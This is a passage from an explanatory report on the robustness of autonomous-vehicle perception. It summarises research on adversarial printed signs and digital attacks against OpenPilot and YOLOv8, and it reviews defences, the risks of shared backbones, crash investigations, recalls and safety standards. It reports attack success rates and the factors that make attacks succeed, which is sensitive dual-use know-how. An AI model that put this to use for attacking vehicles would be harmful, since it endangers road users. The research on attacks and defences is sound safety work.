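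This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and suppose an attack succeeds in each with probability x. Hiding a real sign requires success in every stretch, while a fake sign needs only one:

chance of hiding a sign = xᵐ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x at 50 percent and five stretches, an attacker hides a sign 3 percent of the time and fakes one 97 percent of the time.

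They applied a version of this formula, in which x varies with distance, to outdoor measurements of printed signs. The table compares two percentages: the ordinary average over frames and the estimated success rate against a car with this kind of memory. "Transfer" is the average over six detectors that the attacker had not used.

| Attack | White-box: frames | White-box: with memory | Transfer: frames | Transfer: with memory |
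|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

An attack that looks moderately successful can thus be almost useless if it rarely works at one range of distances. FTE, for example, worked in only 3.1 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Oddly, RP2 and FTE do better in the transfer test than in the white-box test once memory is included. This can happen because the transfer figure is an average over six detectors, so a few detectors that fail at nearly every distance can raise it.

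The same calculation gave much higher success rates for fake signs. SIB's version had an estimated success rate of 87.6 percent in the white-box test and 64.2 percent in the transfer test. Wang and colleagues didn't try fake signs on the commercial cars, so these estimates still need a road test.

Memory can't fully explain why most attacks on the cars failed. C1 has no such memory, yet every attack on it failed, while C2 has it and was the only car the attacks fooled. The makers' private training data, a different network design or a stricter threshold could also explain the failures, and an outsider can't separate these causes.

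The low speed probably also helped the cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, at which a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. A car with memory therefore had many more chances to recognise the sign than it would on a real road, and some of the failed attacks might succeed at normal speed.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by five brands, but tested only one model from each of four. A brand may use different systems in different models, so "at least" is too strong.

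### OpenPilot and YOLOv8

OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma.ai, has public code, so researchers can study its network directly. This multi-task network, Supercombo, finds lane lines and vehicles ahead and plans the car's path. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked Supercombo's estimate of the distance to the vehicle in front. They altered that vehicle's pixels in recorded driving video, so the attacks were digital and never passed through a camera.

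The table gives the average error in metres at the shortest and longest distances tested. A positive error means the vehicle appears farther away than it is. FGSM is an attack that takes a single gradient step, and CAP-Attack updates its pattern as the video runs.

| Attack | Vehicle within 20 m | Vehicle at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| FGSM | 18.34 | 4.65 |
| CAP-Attack | 29.62 | 6.83 |
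| Auto-PGD | 34.45 | 8.49 |

The average error from Auto-PGD would make a vehicle 15 metres ahead appear about 49 metres away, so the car might brake far too late. Errors were largest at close range, probably because a nearby vehicle fills more of the image and gives the attacker more pixels to change. Random noise again had almost no effect.

Chen and colleagues also compared defences. The next table shows their results against the Auto-PGD attack, where a negative error means the vehicle appears closer than it is. "Mixed adversarial training" means retraining on examples from all four attacks, counting random noise as one of them.

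| Defence | Error within 20 m | Error at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 2.20 |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.04 | −21.25 |
| Mixed adversarial training | 5.84 | 1.47 |
| Restoring the image with a diffusion model | 4.98 | −3.77 |

Random changes to the image nearly solved the problem at close range but made distant vehicles appear more than 20 metres too close, which could cause unnecessary braking. The diffusion model, a generative model that reconstructs a clean image from a damaged one, gave the smallest error at close range but took one to two seconds per image, far too slow for driving.

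Adversarial training looks best in this table because it adds no delay once the network is trained. But it also made the network underestimate the distance to vehicles 60 to 80 metres away by an average of 43 metres under random noise, whereas the original network was almost exactly right. Chen and colleagues appear to have tested the retrained networks on images attacked beforehand. An attacker who recomputed the perturbation for the new weights could do more damage, as with the earlier defences that passed weak tests.

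Chen and colleagues' results for stop signs are harder to trust. A YOLOv8 detector scored an AP50 of 70.5 percent under random noise, 72.7 under FGSM, 89.0 under RP2 and 95.1 under Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD is normally by far the strongest of these and should bring an undefended detector's score close to zero. They suggest that its effect was limited because the detector had only one class to find, but the attack may also have been poorly suited to the detector's loss. The 95.1 percent score is therefore not good evidence that YOLOv8 is robust. Blurring raised the score under noise from 70.5 to 94.6 percent, which suggests that it can protect against ordinary image noise with little computation.

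### Adversarial training for an end-to-end driving model

In an *end-to-end* driving model, perception, prediction and planning are trained together. UniAD, for example, has modules that track objects, map the road, predict how other road users will move and which space they will occupy, and plan the car's path. Errors in perception can affect every later module, so making the detector robust may not be enough.

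In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended adversarial training to end-to-end driving models. Ordinary adversarial training disturbs only the input image, but their method, MA2T, also disturbs the inputs of the later modules, with all the disturbances chosen to increase the sum of the modules' losses. It starts from a model that can already drive, because training from scratch would take too long.

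MA2T also adjusts how much each module's loss counts. At every step, it computes the ratio of a module's latest loss to its previous one. Suppose the tracking loss falls by 10 percent and the planning loss by 30 percent. Their ratios are 0.9 and 0.7, so tracking gets more weight in the next step because it is improving more slowly. To avoid sudden jumps, the method averages the new weight with the old one:

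new weight = r · old weight + (1 − r) · weight from the latest ratios,

where r sets how slowly the weights change.

Zhang and colleagues report that their adversarial training improved several driving models on nuScenes by 5 to 10 percentage points over other forms of adversarial training. They also tested the trained model in the CARLA simulator, where its decisions affect what the camera records next, and found it more resilient, even to natural image damage.

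The method increases the sum of the losses, which can leave some modules almost undisturbed, as with multi-task networks. It also adds disturbances inside the model, while someone with a printed poster can change only the image. These tests were digital or simulated, so they don't show whether the training would help against a real object.

### Printed objects and shared backbones

Very few physical tests measure two perception tasks on the same frames. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) used patches that look like manhole covers to attack both depth estimation and segmentation in a simulated driving scene, but it didn't test object detection. OpenPilot's network would be a good one to test on two tasks, because it detects lanes and vehicles from the same images. Chen and colleagues measured only the distance to the vehicle ahead, so their results don't show whether lane detection failed too.

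These tests also rarely vary the backbone in a controlled way. Wang, Xie and colleagues included two Faster R-CNN detectors with different backbones in their transfer test, but reported only an average over all six detectors. Their results therefore don't show whether printed signs work better on detectors that share a backbone with the attacker's model. In digital tests, sharing the target's backbone helped the attacker most when the perturbation was faint. A printed pattern can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, so sharing a backbone may matter less for it.

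Other sensors could provide a backup that doesn't depend on the camera's backbone. Radar might still detect a pedestrian whose shirt fools the camera's detector, but it can't read a stop sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues looked up 13 car brands with sign recognition, and for 12 of them the websites and manuals mentioned only a camera for that task.

Tracking and memory help most when the perception functions fail at different times. Suppose a printed pattern hides a pedestrian from the detector in 90 percent of one-second stretches, and from the segmentation network equally often. The car approaches her for four seconds, and one second of correct output from either function makes it brake. If both functions always fail together, the probability that the pattern hides her for the whole approach is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. If they fail independently, it is 0.81⁴, or 43 percent. For a ten-second approach,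 the probabilities would be 35 and 12 percent.

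## What deployed vehicles, crash reports and recalls show

Tesla and Waymo have both described driving systems in which several functions use the same learned features, so vehicles on public roads also have the sharing that researchers study. Official records show that deployed systems misread scenes, but the records usually describe what the car did wrong without identifying which part of the network was responsible. They are therefore weak evidence about backbones.

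### What the makers have disclosed

Tesla described its network in detail at AI Day, a technical presentation in 2021. *Tesla AI Day* (2021), an outsider's written summary, describes one neural network that takes images from eight cameras and outputs a 3D representation of kerbs, traffic signs and cars. According to a third-party transcript, *Tesla AI day 2021*, the features pass through a feature pyramid and then to separate heads for each task. Tesla called this design a HydraNet.

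According to another set of notes on the talk, *Tesla AI Day*, Tesla's engineers saved the backbone's feature maps to disk and fine-tuned the heads on them. The backbone therefore stayed fixed during that stage, as in the frozen-backbone experiments, though the engineers could retrain the whole network at other times. Tesla hasn't published the weights, so outsiders can't check whether the backbone came from a public one.

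Tesla now describes its system as end-to-end, so perception and planning probably share many features. How much of the 2021 design remains is unknown.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces objects, scene labels and learned features for later tasks. Waymo also trained a vision-language model using Google's general-purpose Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving data. This model runs alongside the encoder and helps with rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path.

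These models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. Waymo has disclosed that it reuses a general pretrained model, but not how many of that model's weaknesses carry over to the smaller ones.

Waymo uses the same foundation model to build its driving software, its simulator and an automatic critic that searches driving logs for mistakes. A weakness in that model could in principle affect both the car and the tools meant to find the car's mistakes.

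Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company now prefers fewer, larger models because the industry's earlier separate models for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights became too hard to maintain as systems grew. An independent layer in the car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. How independent this layer is depends on its inputs, which Waymo doesn't fully describe. If it relies on the shared encoder's list of objects, it can't protect a pedestrian the encoder missed.

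Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, uses one perception subsystem for cameras and another for radar and lidar. Each builds its own model of the surroundings, according to Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*. The company tested them in two fleets, one with only cameras and the other without cameras.

Mobileye calculates the chance of missing a critical object by multiplying the two subsystems' chances of missing it. On this basis, its *True Redundancy* claims that tens of thousands of hours of validation data are enough, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that combines the sensors early. If each subsystem missed a critical object in one hour out of 10,000, independent misses would coincide in one hour out of 100 million. By the earlier formula, a correlation of only 0.01 would raise that to about one in a million. Independence is more plausible for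 different sensors than for two heads on one backbone, but it isn't guaranteed. Functions within the camera subsystem could also share a backbone.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the perception failure almost second by second. The system, which combined lidar, radar and cameras to classify objects, detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h), but then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

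| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
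| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the class changed, the software did not use her previous positions to predict her path. Together, those positions would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's path. Instead, the software usually treated her as stationary at first. If it continued to classify her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it then predicted that she would follow the lane.

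The car could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits it needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds it still had just enough room, but the software predicted that the woman would stay in the next lane.

Uber's system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than its limits allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. At 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator, whose job was to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators.

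The Volvo had its own separate emergency braking system, which might have helped, but Uber's software disabled it whenever that software was driving. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the companies considered the Volvo and Uber systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. After the crash, the companies solved both problems and left Volvo's system on.

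The NTSB didn't attribute the crash to a backbone. Every class in its timeline came from radar or lidar, so the timeline doesn't show how the camera network classified the pedestrian. The system reported no sensor or software failure, and its design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Poor features could have contributed to the changing classes, but the system made those changes much more dangerous by discarding her earlier positions.

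Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. The company replayed the sensor data through a newer version and reported that this version would have recognised her as a pedestrian 88 metres away and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. The newer version also included other changes, so the replay doesn't show which change fixed the classification.

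### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's constant attention. FSD relies only on cameras and has software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs them and warn the driver. NHTSA suspects that this software sometimes fails to do either.

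The preliminary investigation began in October 2024 and covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026 after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In Tesla's answers, NHTSA found further crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

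Tesla has changed the software but hasn't recalled the cars over this alleged defect. It began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's analysis. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know which cars had received it. NHTSA's investigation remained open in October 2026 and covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

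In this documented example, glare affects two functions. It can hide a vehicle while the software that should warn about glare also fails. As in the earlier example of thick fog, a shared backbone needn't be the cause, and Tesla hasn't disclosed whether the warning software shares a backbone with the rest of FSD.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. The document's contents aren't public, and its title alone doesn't show that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

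### Waymo's recalls

In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis that could run into gates, chains and similar barriers, a fault it had already addressed with a software update. Its later recalls involve scenes that require more interpretation. The table shows what was known about them as of late November 2026.

| Recall | Vehicles | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses, December 2025 | Nearly 3,000 in the later investigation | Software update in November 2025 | NHTSA is investigating whether it worked |
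| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Weather limits and map changes | Final remedy was still in development at the time of filing |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Software update from 16 June | Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, then stopped again in November |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488, by one press count | No freeway driving for now | Final remedy in development |
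| Officers directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488, by one press count | Software update | Completed on 6 November |

The school-bus recall followed incidents in which Waymo robotaxis drove past school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop signs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo installed the update across the fleet in less than two weeks. But Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents came after the remedy date, and NHTSA is investigating why. The cars may have failed to detect the signs, or detected them and responded wrongly.

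The flooding recall is similarly ambiguous. According to NHTSA (2026), the software may slow the car and then drive it into standing water on a higher-speed road. The slowing suggests that the car detected something, so it may have misjudged the water or made a bad decision about it. Waymo first kept its cars away from roads at high risk of flooding, which reduces the danger without necessarily changing the network. NHTSA recorded that a final remedy was still to come.

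NHTSA (2026) describes a fault in which a car may enter a closed freeway work zone and continue at speed. An early account of the remedy, published by NHTSA, included software to detect that the car is already inside such a zone. That feature suggests a weakness in recognising the whole scene, although the car might have detected each cone and sign correctly. Waymo began the update on 16 June 2026 and returned to freeways nine days later, according to NHTSA.

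California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after its robotaxis again entered active construction zones, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued the closed-lane recall. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

The recall over officers directing traffic followed a crash in May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises Waymo's filing and also provides the figure of 4,488 vehicles, but it is a less authoritative source. An officer signalled a robotaxi to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. As in Tempe, the system had detected something important but failed to properly use what it had seen earlier. A better backbone wouldn't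 necessarily have prevented either crash.

### Why records rarely identify a network component

A developer issuing a recall has to identify an unsafe behaviour and remedy it, but doesn't have to find the layer that caused it. NHTSA's notice for the construction-zone recall lists the faulty component only as self-driving software. That label would be the same whether the developer retrained a network, added a rule or restricted where the car drives.

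The public also sees only part of the evidence, because NHTSA lets a manufacturer request confidential treatment for business information and submit a redacted version for public release. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that redactions in federal filings limit what the public can learn about those crashes. Basic facts can also be uncertain. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, in October 2026, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators hadn't independently confirmed that it was active.

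It is also hard to trace a crash to the backbone because logs mostly record outputs, such as object classes and predicted paths. To show that the backbone was at fault, investigators would need to replay the recorded sensor data through the same system with a different backbone and comparable heads. That requires the manufacturer's weights and training methods as well as the crash data.

In a July 2026 letter that goes further than most public records, NHTSA asked Tesla how many training and test images of fog, glare and dust it used for two versions of its visibility-warning software, and how often each version gave false alarms or missed a problem. The answers could reveal gaps in the training data. But in its 24 requests, NHTSA did not specifically ask whether the software started from a pretrained model or shares a backbone with other functions.

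None of the crash reports, investigations and recalls described here attributes a crash to an adversarial attack or a reused backbone. They are a small selection, so other reports might. This is also weak evidence that such crashes don't happen, because investigators seldom tested for either cause. They might find a suspicious sticker still on a sign after a crash, but an error inherited from pretraining would look like any other misclassification.

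Repeated failures across a fleet don't establish that the backbone is at fault either. Cars with the same software and hardware tend to respond alike to the same scene, whether the fault lies in the backbone, a head, the tracker or the planner. Uber's other Volvos ran the same system as the car in Tempe, and AutoSpies reports that three Waymo vehicles entered one active construction zone. Because the cars share a system, a maker can correct a fault in all of them at once, but an inadequate correction also reaches every car.

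Comparing failures across makers would be more informative. If cars with related backbones but different heads and planners all misread the same unusual object, while cars with unrelated backbones recognised it, the backbone would be a plausible cause. Makers don't publish enough about their networks for outsiders to make that comparison.

### What safety standards ask for

Under ISO 26262, the established standard for failures in vehicle electronics, a developer who relies on two components to back each other up must analyse whether one fault could disable both. However, a network can miss a pedestrian even when every component works as designed.

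ISO 21448 covers that kind of failure. Under the standard, developers identify conditions, such as glare or an unusual object, that expose a weakness in the intended design, then reduce the risk and test what remains. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, which fall under separate cybersecurity standards. When two heads share a backbone, a relevant test would check whether the same condition makes both miss the same object.

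ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, covering safety requirements, training data, testing, error analysis and monitoring after release. Reusing a pretrained backbone makes this guidance harder to follow because the driving system's developer may not know exactly which images were used in pretraining or what flaws the backbone has. A convincing safety case would therefore need tests of the finished system for inherited errors, as well as records of the driving data used for fine-tuning.

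Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 prohibits a shared backbone. A carmaker can use one and still argue that the car is safe, for example because radar provides an independent check. But if it claims that segmentation backs up detection, it needs evidence of how often both fail together.
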